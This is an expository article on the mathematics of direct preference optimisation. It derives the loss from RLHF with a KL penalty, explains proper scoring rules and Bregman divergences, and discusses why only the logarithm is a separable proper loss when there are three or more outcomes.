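# Proper losses for preference optimisation: what is lost when direct preference optimisation departs from the KL divergence

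## How direct preference optimisation turns comparisons into a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from an older, more laborious procedure. The derivation relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Many later methods follow the same approach but replace the KL divergence with another function. Whether training still arrives at the distribution its designers intended depends on the replacement, and the steps of the original derivation explain why.

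The older procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, collect comparisons between pairs of answers, and fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly while keeping it close to the fine-tuned model. DPO replaces the reward fitting and the reinforcement learning with a single loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. When they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Lambert says in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF,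 that people needed until the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked, and that research on such methods then grew quickly.

### The ingredients

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive tokens. The model is therefore a *policy*, written π(y|x). The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually the fine-tuned model from the start of the pipeline. A *reward* r(x, y) is a number that measures how good a response is. Nobody observes the reward. Each example in the data is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, the response somebody chose, and the response they rejected.

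To get from choices to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. It sets the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ to

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. Gaps also add up, so if people choose B over A 73% of the time and C over B 73% of the time, the model requires them to choose C over A 88% of the time, which real groups of people may not do.

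The last ingredient is the KL divergence itself:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

For each response, the KL divergence takes the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's, then averages the logarithm of that ratio over responses drawn from the new policy. The result is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the new policy gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

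### From reward to loss in four steps

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference. This is the first step, and so far it is only a statement of what the designers want: high reward, at a limited distance from the starting model.

The second step solves the problem exactly. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm of the KL term. Maximising the objective then amounts to minimising the average, under π, of

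log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))].

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing by its sum, Z(x), repairs that and defines a proper probability distribution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π\*, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique solution. It is the *target policy* of RLHF with a KL penalty, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

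Knowing π\* is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could produce. The third step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

The reward is β times a log ratio, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt.

In the fourth step that awkward term disappears. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on a difference of rewards, and β log Z(x) occurs in both of them, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy in the place of π\* and maximise the likelihood of the choices people made. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l the loss is

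−log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This is the logistic loss used in ordinary classification. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of the two models. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) stands in for the reward and is called the *implicit reward*.

Dropping log Z(x) does not change the target policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same choices and the same target policy if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Among reward functions that differ in this way, the implicit reward is the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

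### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The reference policy is therefore least likely to produce the best response, C.

| Response | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Target | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
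| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.358 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | 0.973 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 2.645 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the target. B's probability falls slightly even though its reward is higher than A's, because B's reward of 1 is just below log Z, which is 1.027.

The target policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a KL penalty of 0.323, for a net value of 1.027. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so its net value is 0.7. Putting all the probability on C gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.609, for a net value of 0.391, which is worse than staying at the reference policy.

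Each log ratio in the last column is the reward minus 1.027. Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the differences between them, and the choice probabilities depend only on those differences. The log ratios of B and A differ by 1, so the implied probability of choosing B over A is σ(1) = 0.731. C and B also differ by 1, so the probability of choosing C over B is the same. C and A differ by 2, so the probability of choosing C over A is 0.881. The original rewards give the same three probabilities, so a policy equal to the target predicts the probabilities of people's choices exactly, and the expected loss cannot go lower.

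The gradient shows how training converges there. Each comparison pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every log ratio is zero and the model predicts 50% for every pair. At the target, B wins 73.1% of its comparisons with A, and each win pushes with strength 0.269. A wins the other 26.9%, and each win pushes with strength 0.731. Multiplying frequency by strength gives 0.197 for both responses, so the pushes balance and the policy stops changing.

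### The target is a compromise

The target policy can give more probability to a response that people choose less often. Raising β to 2, with the same responses and rewards, doubles the penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the target becomes roughly (0.325, 0.322, 0.353). People still choose B over A 73% of the time, but the target gives A slightly more probability than B because the log-ratio of A to B under the reference policy exceeds the reward gap divided by β.

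Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, work out when this happens. The target ranks the preferred response higher only if log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] exceeds −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β. In the example with β = 2, the left side for B against A is −0.511 and the right side is −0.5, so the condition narrowly fails. They conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the condition fails.

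That conclusion seems too strong. The substitution in the fourth step is an identity between reward differences and log ratios, and it holds whichever response the target ranks higher. In the failing example, the implicit rewards of B and A still differ by 1, and the implied chance of choosing B is still 0.731. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that the KL-regularised target both minimises the DPO loss and solves the RLHF problem, with no such condition on the reference policy. Yang and colleagues have found a reason to dislike the target when the reference policy is poor. Swapping divergences first affects a separate matter, which is whether a training method reaches its target.

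### What the derivation assumes about the data

The argument assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward, that the trained model is flexible enough to represent the target, and that comparisons are unlimited and sampled independently from the true choice probabilities.

In the standard recipe, developers sample both responses from the reference policy and then ask people which they prefer. Developers often reuse published comparisons instead. Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's dialogue data, about 170,000 conversations whose responses came from a model they did not have, so they built a substitute reference policy by fine-tuning an available model on only the preferred responses.

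Whether the comparisons cover every response matters more than where the responses come from. Kim and colleagues show that the DPO loss constrains the policy only on responses that occur in the data. Suppose the data in the three-response example compare only A and B, with β = 1. The loss then requires B to be 1.63 times as probable as A but does not constrain the probability of C. The policies (0.342, 0.558, 0.100) and (0.038, 0.062, 0.900) both minimise the loss, though the first produces C 10% of the time and the second 90%. Adding comparisons between B and C fixes C's probability, and comparisons between A and C are then unnecessary, since the two known gaps determine the third.

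### Which parts can change

Three choices went into the derivation, and each has attracted substitutes.

The *divergence* determines the target, which in turn determines the formula for the implicit reward. Earlier work replaced KL with other functions of the ratio between the two policies while keeping the problem tractable, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) widens the set of functions that can be used. The *link* is the increasing function, the sigmoid in DPO, that turns a reward gap into a probability of choice. The *pairwise loss* scores each predicted choice against the actual one. DPO uses the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the actual choice, while identity preference optimisation (IPO), one of the variants in Lambert's lecture, uses the squared distance between the gap in log ratios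 and the constant 1/(2β).

A new divergence changes the target even if the rewards stay the same, so a method that uses one should be judged by whether its loss leads to the target of its own objective, not to the KL target. A new link or pairwise loss doesn't affect how the target depends on the reward, but it can change the reward inferred from the comparisons.

In DPO, all three parts come from the logarithm. The KL divergence averages a log ratio, the sigmoid is the inverse of the log-odds, and the loss is a negative log-probability. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this observation and mostly examines how much freedom designers have. It shows, among other things, that the final loss need not be convex and that the Bradley–Terry model is only one of many models of choice that fit the same scheme. The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *Principled Foundations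 for Preference Optimization* and was presented under its new title at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

They also asked whether a replacement for KL is *proper*, meaning, roughly, that it comes from a loss whose expected value is lowest at the true distribution. They show that the third step still works for a broad class of divergences. The reward equals a term shared by all responses plus a function of the new policy minus the same function of the reference policy, and the shared term still cancels in a comparison. With KL, that function is the logarithm of a single response's probability, but with another divergence it may involve the probabilities of all possible responses, which are too many to list.

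Zhou and colleagues prove that with three or more possible responses, no function other than the logarithm is proper in the convenient form where each response's reward depends only on its own probability. They warn that for methods that depart from KL "the risk is real to break properness", and they count AlphaPO, a DPO variant that uses a power of the probability in place of the logarithm, among the methods at risk. IPO keeps DPO's log ratios and changes only the loss applied to them, so this result hardly applies to it.

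## What it means for a loss to be proper

A weather forecaster believes that tomorrow's chances of dry weather, rain and snow are 60%, 30% and 10%. The weather service pays the forecaster by a formula based on the probabilities announced and the weather that follows. Under some formulas, the forecaster expects to earn most by announcing those same probabilities, and under others by exaggerating. Statisticians call a formula *proper* if forecasters maximise their expected pay by announcing what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to 1952 and the word to 1968. They treat scores as rewards to maximise. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats them as losses to minimise, as in machine learning.

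### Savage's definition

Suppose there are n possible outcomes. Let p be their true distribution, q the predicted one, and ℓ_i(q) the loss when the prediction was q and outcome i occurs. The expected loss is

L(p, q) = Σ_i p_i · ℓ_i(q).

The statistician Leonard Savage analysed losses of this form in 1971. The loss is proper if L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q) for all p and q, and *strictly proper* if equality holds only when q = p. The condition covers every p because whoever chooses the loss does not know in advance which p is true.

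The true probabilities enter this formula only as weights, so L is linear in p. This makes the loss usable even though nobody observes p. If the weather service averages ℓ_i(q) for the observed weather over many days with the same true chances, the average approaches L(p, q). Suppose ten such days bring six dry days, three rainy ones and one with snow. Under the log loss, ℓ_i(q) = −log q_i, the honest forecast has a loss of 0.511 on a dry day, 1.204 on a rainy day and 2.303 on a snowy day, for an average of 0.898. The service can calculate this average from its records, but it can't calculate the squared distance Σ(p_i − q_i)², because that requires p itself.

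Gneiting and Raftery describe a general estimation method that relies on this property. One picks a strictly proper score, averages it over the sample, and keeps the parameters with the best average. As the sample grows, those parameters approach the true ones. Maximum likelihood is the special case that uses the log loss. DPO works the same way. Each observation is a particular person's choice of response B over response A on a particular occasion, not the 73.1% rate at which people choose B.

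### The log loss and the Brier score

The main rival to the log loss is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It takes the squared distance between the forecast and a list with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others:

ℓ_i(q) = Σ_j ([i = j] − q_j)²,

where [i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. The absolute loss replaces the squares with absolute values. The table gives the expected loss of five forecasts when the true chances are 60%, 30% and 10%.

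| Forecast (dry, rain, snow) | Log loss | Brier score | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.898 | 0.540 | 1.080 |
| Overconfident (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 1.003 | 0.605 | 0.940 |
| Snow almost ruled out (0.69, 0.30, 0.01) | 1.044 | 0.556 | 0.990 |
| Uniform (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.099 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Certain of dry weather (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The log loss and the Brier score are both lowest for the honest forecast. The absolute loss resembles the Brier score but is lowest for the forecast that claims certainty. It simplifies to 2(1 − q_i), so its expected value falls whenever probability moves to the likeliest outcome. In *Composite Multiclass Losses*, Williamson, Vernet and Reid (2016) class the log and Brier losses as strictly proper and the absolute loss as improper. They give the 0–1 loss, which is 1 whenever the outcome with the highest predicted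 probability fails to occur, as an example of a loss that is proper but not strictly proper. Every forecast in the table that puts dry weather first has an expected 0–1 loss of 0.4, so the honest forecast does no better or worse than the others in that group.

Adjusting a proper loss can also make it improper. Meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's average score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper.

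Two strictly proper losses share the same best forecast but can rank the others differently. The log loss ranks the overconfident forecast above the one that almost rules out snow, and the Brier score ranks them the other way round. The log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 2. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other outcomes. If the forecast gives dry weather 60%, the Brier score for a dry day is 0.26 when the rest is split 30–10 and 0.24 when it is split 20–20. The log loss is 0.511 in both cases because it is *separable*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

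### Regret and Bregman divergences

Even the honest forecast has an expected log loss of 0.898, because the weather is uncertain. The *regret* of a forecast is its expected loss beyond that minimum:

R(p, q) = L(p, q) − L(p, p).

For every proper loss, the regret R(p, q) is the vertical gap, at p, between a convex function φ and its tangent plane at q. The function is φ(p) = −L(p, p), the lowest expected loss with its sign reversed. For a fixed forecast q, −L(p, q) is linear in p, so its graph is a plane. Properness means that −L(p, q) is never greater than φ(p) and equals it when p = q, so the plane touches the graph of φ at q and lies on or below it everywhere else. A function with such a plane at every point is convex, and the planes are its tangents.

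That gap is the *Bregman divergence* with *generator* φ. If g_i(q) are the slopes of the tangent at q, its formula is

D_φ(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − Σ_i (p_i − q_i) · g_i(q).

The slopes are −ℓ_i(q). Substituting them gives

D_φ(p, q) = −L(p, p) + L(q, q) + [L(p, q) − L(q, q)] = L(p, q) − L(p, p),

which is the regret.

One can also start from any convex φ and build a proper loss:

ℓ_i(q) = −φ(q) − g_i(q) + Σ_j q_j · g_j(q).

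A loss can be built from the tangents to a convex function φ. If outcomes follow the distribution p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is minus the height at p of the tangent to φ at q. A tangent never rises above φ, so the expected loss is at least −φ(p). The forecast q = p achieves this minimum, which makes the loss proper. If φ is strictly convex, each tangent touches it at only one point, so q = p is the only best forecast and the loss is strictly proper.

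McCarthy characterised proper losses through convex functions in 1956, for a finite number of outcomes. Savage developed the theory in 1971, and Hendrickson and Buehler extended McCarthy's result the same year in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. In an article published in 2007, Gneiting and Raftery proved the characterisation for general sets of outcomes, provided that an expected loss is infinite only for a wrong forecast. Williamson and colleagues add that two proper losses with the same lowest expected loss are equal almost everywhere, so choosing a proper loss is practically the same as choosing a convex function.

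For the log loss, the generator is φ(p) = Σ p_i log p_i and the regret is

R(p, q) = −Σ p_i log q_i + Σ p_i log p_i = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i) = KL(p ‖ q).

The KL divergence is thus the regret of the log loss. In the table, the expected log loss is 1.003 for the overconfident forecast and 0.898 for the honest one, and the difference, 0.105, is the KL divergence between them. For the Brier score, the generator is Σp_i² − 1 and the regret is the squared distance Σ(p_i − q_i)². The weather service cannot compute this distance without knowing p, but it can minimise the distance by minimising the expected Brier score, because the two differ only by an amount that does not depend on the forecast.

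### What regret has to do with the implicit reward

In the penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref), the trained policy stands where the truth stood and the reference policy stands where the forecast stood. Suppose a designer replaces KL with the regret R of another proper loss and looks for the policy that maximises E[r(x, y)] − β · R(π, π_ref). The slope of the regret with respect to the probability of response i is ℓ_i(π_ref) − ℓ_i(π), up to a constant that all responses share. At an optimum where every response has a positive probability, therefore,

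r(x, y_i) = λ + β · [ℓ_i(π_ref) − ℓ_i(π)],

where λ is the same for all responses to the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues derived a general formula for the implicit reward of a response. With the loss written out, the reward is β times the reduction in loss from using the trained policy instead of the reference policy as a forecast, if that response turns out to be the outcome. For the log loss, the reduction is log π − log π_ref, which is DPO's log ratio. In the earlier example with three responses, the probability of C rose from 0.2 to 0.529, so its log loss fell from 1.609 to 0.637. The reduction of 0.973 was C's implicit reward.

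### Losses on a single comparison

A comparison has only two outcomes, so one number describes a prediction. Let q be the predicted probability that the first response wins and p the true one. Let ℓ_1(q) be the loss if the first response wins and ℓ_0(q) the loss if it loses. Then

L(p, q) = p · ℓ_1(q) + (1 − p) · ℓ_0(q).

These two functions are the *partial losses*. For the log loss they are −log q and −log(1 − q), and for the squared loss they are (1 − q)² and q².

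Properness ties the two together. The expected loss must have zero slope at q = p, whatever p is, so smooth partial losses must satisfy

−ℓ_1′(q)/(1 − q) = ℓ_0′(q)/q = w(q)

for some function w that is never negative. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, build much of their theory on this condition. Once a designer has chosen one partial loss, the other follows, apart from a constant. The slope of the expected loss is (q − p) · w(q), so it never points away from p, and w sets how steep it is. For the squared loss w is 2 everywhere. For the log loss it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at q = 0.5 and about 101 at q = 0.99, so the log loss weighs errors near certainty far more heavily.

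In DPO, the link turns the gap v between two implicit rewards into a probability. Reid and Williamson use the word for the function that goes from probabilities to scores, which makes the sigmoid an inverse link. A *proper composite loss* is a loss on scores that one gets by passing the score through a link and applying a proper loss to the result. Passing v through the sigmoid and applying the log loss gives

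ℓ_1(σ(v)) = −log σ(v) = log(1 + e^(−v)),

ℓ_0(σ(v)) = −log(1 − σ(v)) = log(1 + e^v).

The first formula is the logistic loss. The second is the same function with the sign of v reversed, because 1 − σ(v) = σ(−v). DPO needs only one formula because it always lists the chosen response first. The slope of the expected loss in v is σ(v) − p, the error in the predicted probability, because the sigmoid's slope, q(1 − q), cancels the log loss's weight.

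A loss on scores cannot be combined with just any link. Reid and Williamson show that if a smooth loss charges h(v) for a win and h(−v) for a defeat, it is proper only through the link

h′(−v) / [h′(−v) + h′(v)],

apart from some freedom where h is flat. For the logistic loss this works out to σ(v). For the exponential loss, h(v) = e^(−v), it is σ(2v). If people choose B over A 73.1% of the time, the exponential loss is lowest at v = 0.5, although the Bradley–Terry reward gap is 1. The loss is proper, but anyone who reads its scores as Bradley–Terry rewards will be wrong by a factor of two.

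Williamson and colleagues say that the proper loss controls statistical behaviour, while the link is "essentially just a parametrisation" and should be chosen to make optimisation easier. That fits ordinary classification, where only the predicted probability matters, but not preference training, where the link also affects the inferred rewards.

### Three questions about one objective

A DPO-style method has a divergence between policies and a loss on comparisons. It helps to ask separately whether the divergence is proper, whether the loss is proper, and whether training works.

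The divergence between π and π_ref can be the regret of a proper loss for distributions over all possible responses. KL and the squared distance both qualify. The argument about estimating a loss from samples does not apply here, because a developer can evaluate both π and π_ref. Zhou and colleagues instead ask for properness so that a policy that has finished one round of training is the best starting point for the next.

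Whether the pairwise loss is proper concerns the two outcomes of one comparison, with scores converted to probabilities by the link that describes people's choices. The logistic loss is proper in this sense if the Bradley–Terry model holds. A designer could keep KL but replace the log loss with the absolute loss, which is 1 − q when B wins and q when B loses, where q is the predicted probability that people choose B over A. If people choose B 73.1% of the time, the expected absolute loss is lowest at q = 1 rather than 0.731. Training would therefore widen the reward gap without limit and push A's probability towards zero, even though the KL divergence is still the regret of a proper loss.

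A developer ultimately cares whether minimising the whole objective returns its target policy. Using a proper divergence and a proper pairwise loss does not guarantee this. The objective may still return its target when the divergence is not the regret of any proper loss, and this category includes many f-divergences, which average a function of the ratio under the reference policy.

### When a proper pairwise loss leads to the target

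If the pairwise loss is strictly proper and its link matches the way people choose, the expected loss for each pair is lowest exactly when the gap in implicit rewards equals the gap in true rewards. The expected objective sums these losses over the pairs in the data, so a policy that gets every gap right minimises it. Under four conditions, the target policy is the only such policy.

The formula for the implicit reward holds only if the target is an *interior solution*, meaning that it gives every response a probability above zero. Take the three responses from the earlier example, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Replace KL with the squared distance and set β to 0.5. The implicit reward is then π − π_ref, apart from terms that all responses share. To match the true reward gaps, the policy would need the probabilities −0.5, 0.3 and 1.2, which is impossible.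 The policy that maximises reward minus penalty is (0, 0.05, 0.95). Its implicit rewards for B and A differ by only 0.25, so it predicts that people choose B over A 56% of the time, when they do so 73% of the time. Minimising the logistic loss, with equally many comparisons of each pair, gives a different policy, about (0, 0.10, 0.90). Training therefore does not recover the target, even though the divergence and the pairwise loss are both proper and the data cover every pair. KL avoids this problem because the exponential of a finite reward is positive, so the target gives some probability to everything the reference policy can produce.

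The comparisons must also link all the responses. Otherwise part of the policy stays undetermined, as C's probability did when the data compared only A and B. With unlimited data on each comparison, n − 1 comparisons that form an unbroken chain are enough for n responses.

The gaps in implicit reward between responses must be enough to determine the policy. Williamson and colleagues prove that the list of losses ℓ_1(q), …, ℓ_n(q) of a strictly proper loss identifies q. Comparisons give only the differences between implicit rewards, but these are also enough. Suppose two different policies, π and π′, gave the same gap for every pair. Then ℓ_i(π′) would equal ℓ_i(π) + c for every response, with the same constant c. If responses are drawn from π, strict properness gives π a lower expected loss than π′, so c must be positive. If they are drawn from π′, the same reasoning makes c negative. This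 is a contradiction, so the two policies must be the same. A divergence that comes from a strictly proper loss therefore meets this condition. One that comes from the 0–1 loss does not, because policies with the same most probable response have identical losses.

Finally, the model must be flexible enough to represent the target. The theory of proper losses treats each input separately, but Williamson and colleagues note that in practice one usually optimises over a restricted class of functions. If the target lies outside that class, training produces a different policy, which depends on the loss. For example, if a forecaster could announce only the overconfident forecast or the one that almost rules out snow, the first would do better under the log loss and the second under the Brier score.

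## Why only the logarithm can score each response by its own probability

Replacing KL with the regret of another proper loss changes the implicit reward of response i to β · [ℓ_i(π_ref) − ℓ_i(π)]. Under the log loss, ℓ_i(π) depends only on the probability of response i, so comparing two responses takes four probabilities, two from π and two from π_ref. Many other proper losses also depend on the probabilities of other responses. The spherical loss, for example, is −q_i/‖q‖, where ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities. For a language model, that sum runs over every text the model could produce. Because ‖q‖ is a divisor, it does not cancel when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

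The obvious way out is to look for a different separable loss. Zhou and colleagues prove that there isn't one. If there are three or more possible outcomes, and the loss is both separable and proper, then

ℓ_i(q) = −K₁ · log q_i + K₂,

where K₁ and K₂ are constants and K₁ is above zero.

Neither constant gives a designer a new option, because K₂ cancels in the difference between ℓ_i(π_ref) and ℓ_i(π), and K₁ only multiplies β. The formula is slightly stricter than necessary. K₂ can differ between outcomes, because a fixed penalty on snowy days adds the same amount to the forecaster's loss whatever the forecast. K₁ = 0 gives a constant loss, which is technically proper because every forecast ties for best, but useless.

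### The proof for smooth losses

Suppose each ℓ_i is differentiable. A forecaster who knows the true distribution p chooses q to minimise Σ p_i · ℓ_i(q_i), subject to the probabilities adding up to one. Adding probability to outcome i changes the expected loss at the rate p_i · ℓ_i′(q_i). If this rate differed between two outcomes, the forecaster could lower the expected loss by moving a little probability from one to the other. So at a minimum where every q_i is positive, the rate must equal the same number λ for every outcome, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint.

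Properness puts the minimum at q = p, which gives the condition

p_i · ℓ_i′(p_i) = λ for every i.

Whether λ can vary with p depends on the number of outcomes. Let g_i(z) = z · ℓ_i′(z). With three outcomes, the condition becomes g_1(p_1) = g_2(p_2) = g_3(p_3) for all positive probabilities that add up to one. If we hold p_1 at 0.2, p_2 can take any value between 0 and 0.8, with p_3 making up the rest, while g_1(0.2) stays the same. So g_2 must be constant between 0 and 0.8. Holding p_1 at smaller and smaller values extends this range to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The same argument shows that g_1 and g_3 are constant, and the condition makes all three constants equal.

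If we write that constant as −K₁, then ℓ_i′(z) = −K₁/z, and integrating gives the logarithm. When K₁ is positive, the regret is K₁ times the KL divergence, which is never negative, so the loss is proper. A negative K₁ would give the honest forecast the highest expected loss instead of the lowest.

The weather example, with true chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, illustrates the condition. For the log loss, p_i · ℓ_i′(p_i) is −1 for all three outcomes, so the forecaster cannot lower the expected loss by moving probability between them. For the separable square loss (1 − q_i)², the three values are −0.48, −0.42 and −0.18, so a forecaster who starts from the true chances can lower the expected loss by about 0.003 by moving one percentage point from snow to dry weather.

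### What the general proof adds

Assuming that the loss is differentiable is a real restriction, because some natural losses have kinks. For example, a cautious designer might cap the log loss at its value for a probability of 0.01. The capped loss is still separable, but it has a kink at 0.01, so a proof that assumes smoothness does not cover it. It is still improper. If the true chance of snow is 0.5%, the forecaster incurs the same loss on a snowy day whether the forecast gives snow 0.5% or zero. The forecaster can therefore lower the expected loss by forecasting zero for snow and spreading the half percentage point over the other outcomes.

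Zhou and colleagues handle such cases through the generator φ(p) = −Σ p_i · ℓ_i(p_i), whose slopes can be computed in two ways. Properness makes them −ℓ_i(p_i), up to a constant shared by all outcomes. Direct differentiation gives −ℓ_i(p_i) − p_i · ℓ_i′(p_i). Setting the two equal again gives the condition that p_i · ℓ_i′(p_i) is the same for every outcome. Where φ has a kink, the proof replaces the derivative with a number between the slopes on the two sides. That number must still be −K₁/z, and since a convex function has no jumps in the interior, the logarithm is again the only solution. The proof also allows a different function ℓ_i for each outcome and does not assume strict properness.

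The theorem as worded is stronger than what its proof establishes. It requires only that the loss be proper for *some* target distribution p with at least three positive probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues comment that no "lucky" target is an exception. Taken literally, this is false. If there are three equally likely outcomes, then by symmetry the expected separable square loss is lowest when the forecast equals p.

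One can tailor a separable loss to any target whose probabilities are all positive. For (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), multiply each (1 − q_i)² by 1/[p_i(1 − p_i)], which gives weights of about 4.17, 4.76 and 11.11. The expected loss is then lowest at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but the weights suit only that distribution. If the three kinds of weather later become equally likely, the same loss is lowest at about (0.111, 0.222, 0.667), so a forecaster who wants to minimise it should announce snow as the probable outcome. The proof assumes that the properness inequality holds for all p and q, which excludes such losses, and on that reading the theorem is correct. Preference training needs the same reading, because the designer has to fix the divergence before knowing which policy the rewards will produce.

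### Why two outcomes are different

With two outcomes the argument breaks at the step that holds one probability still. Fixing p_1 also fixes p_2, so nothing is left to vary. The condition reduces to

p · ℓ_1′(p) = (1 − p) · ℓ_2′(1 − p),

where each loss is a function of its own outcome's probability. If both outcomes use the same function ℓ, the condition requires only that z · ℓ′(z) take the same value at z and at 1 − z. For the log loss it is −1 everywhere. For the square loss it is −2z(1 − z), which is symmetric around one half, so the square loss is proper. The Matushita loss, √((1 − z)/z), also passes, with −1/(2√(z(1 − z))). Zhou and colleagues list both as proper for two outcomes and improper for more.

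With only two outcomes, requiring separability excludes no losses. The second probability is one minus the first, so any loss can be written as a function of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. For example, the Brier score is 2(1 − q_i)², where q_i is that probability.

*Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) overlooks the exception in the first of the two steps it uses to derive the logarithm. That step considers only two outcomes. It concludes from p · s′(p) = (1 − p) · s′(1 − p), where s is a score to maximise, that s′(t) must be c/t, but s(t) = −(1 − t)² satisfies the same equation. The second step does lead to the logarithm, because it adds the assumption that an outcome can be scored in stages. If a group of outcomes has probability r, and one member of the group has probability t given that the group occurs, then s(rt) must equal s(r) + s(t) plus a constant. Among non-constant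 continuous functions, only the logarithm turns products into sums in this way, so the first step is unnecessary. In language models, for example, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The exception is why the theorem constrains one part of a DPO-style objective so much more than another. A comparison has two outcomes, and many pairwise losses are proper. The divergence covers every possible response, so a separable proper loss leaves only KL. (Whether the theorem rules out particular DPO variants depends on which of the two parts they change.)

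### Earlier versions of the theorem

The result is about as old as the theory of proper losses. John McCarthy was the first to state properness clearly, in a 1956 paper, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Zhou and colleagues find a version of the uniqueness result in the same paper, which mentions it as unpublished and assumes that all outcomes share one loss function.

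Ten years later, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) took up the question in educational testing. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, they looked for marking schemes under which students who assign probabilities to the possible answers of a test question do best by reporting their honest degrees of belief. For questions with two possible answers, they gave a method for generating a "virtually inexhaustible number" of such schemes, but for more than two answers they obtained a negative result about a subclass of them.

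Savage gave a proof in 1971. According to Zhou and colleagues, his proof assumes that the loss is strictly proper and differentiable, and it deals with distributions that are partly uniform.

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, wanted to justify choosing the experiment with the highest expected information, since scientists often cannot put a value on what they might learn from an experiment. A later essay of the same title explains the argument. A scientist has to report a probability distribution for some unknown quantity, and receives a utility that depends on the report and the true value. If honest reporting is strictly optimal, and if the utility is smooth and depends only on q, the probability reported for the true value, then the utility must be A · log q + B, where B may vary with the true value. The expected gain from an experiment then equals A times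 the expected reduction in Shannon entropy. B drops out, much as K₂ drops out of the implicit reward. The essay concedes that the condition on what the utility may depend on is harder to motivate than honesty. Preference training provides a practical reason for this condition that the scientist lacks, since nobody can list all the responses to a prompt.

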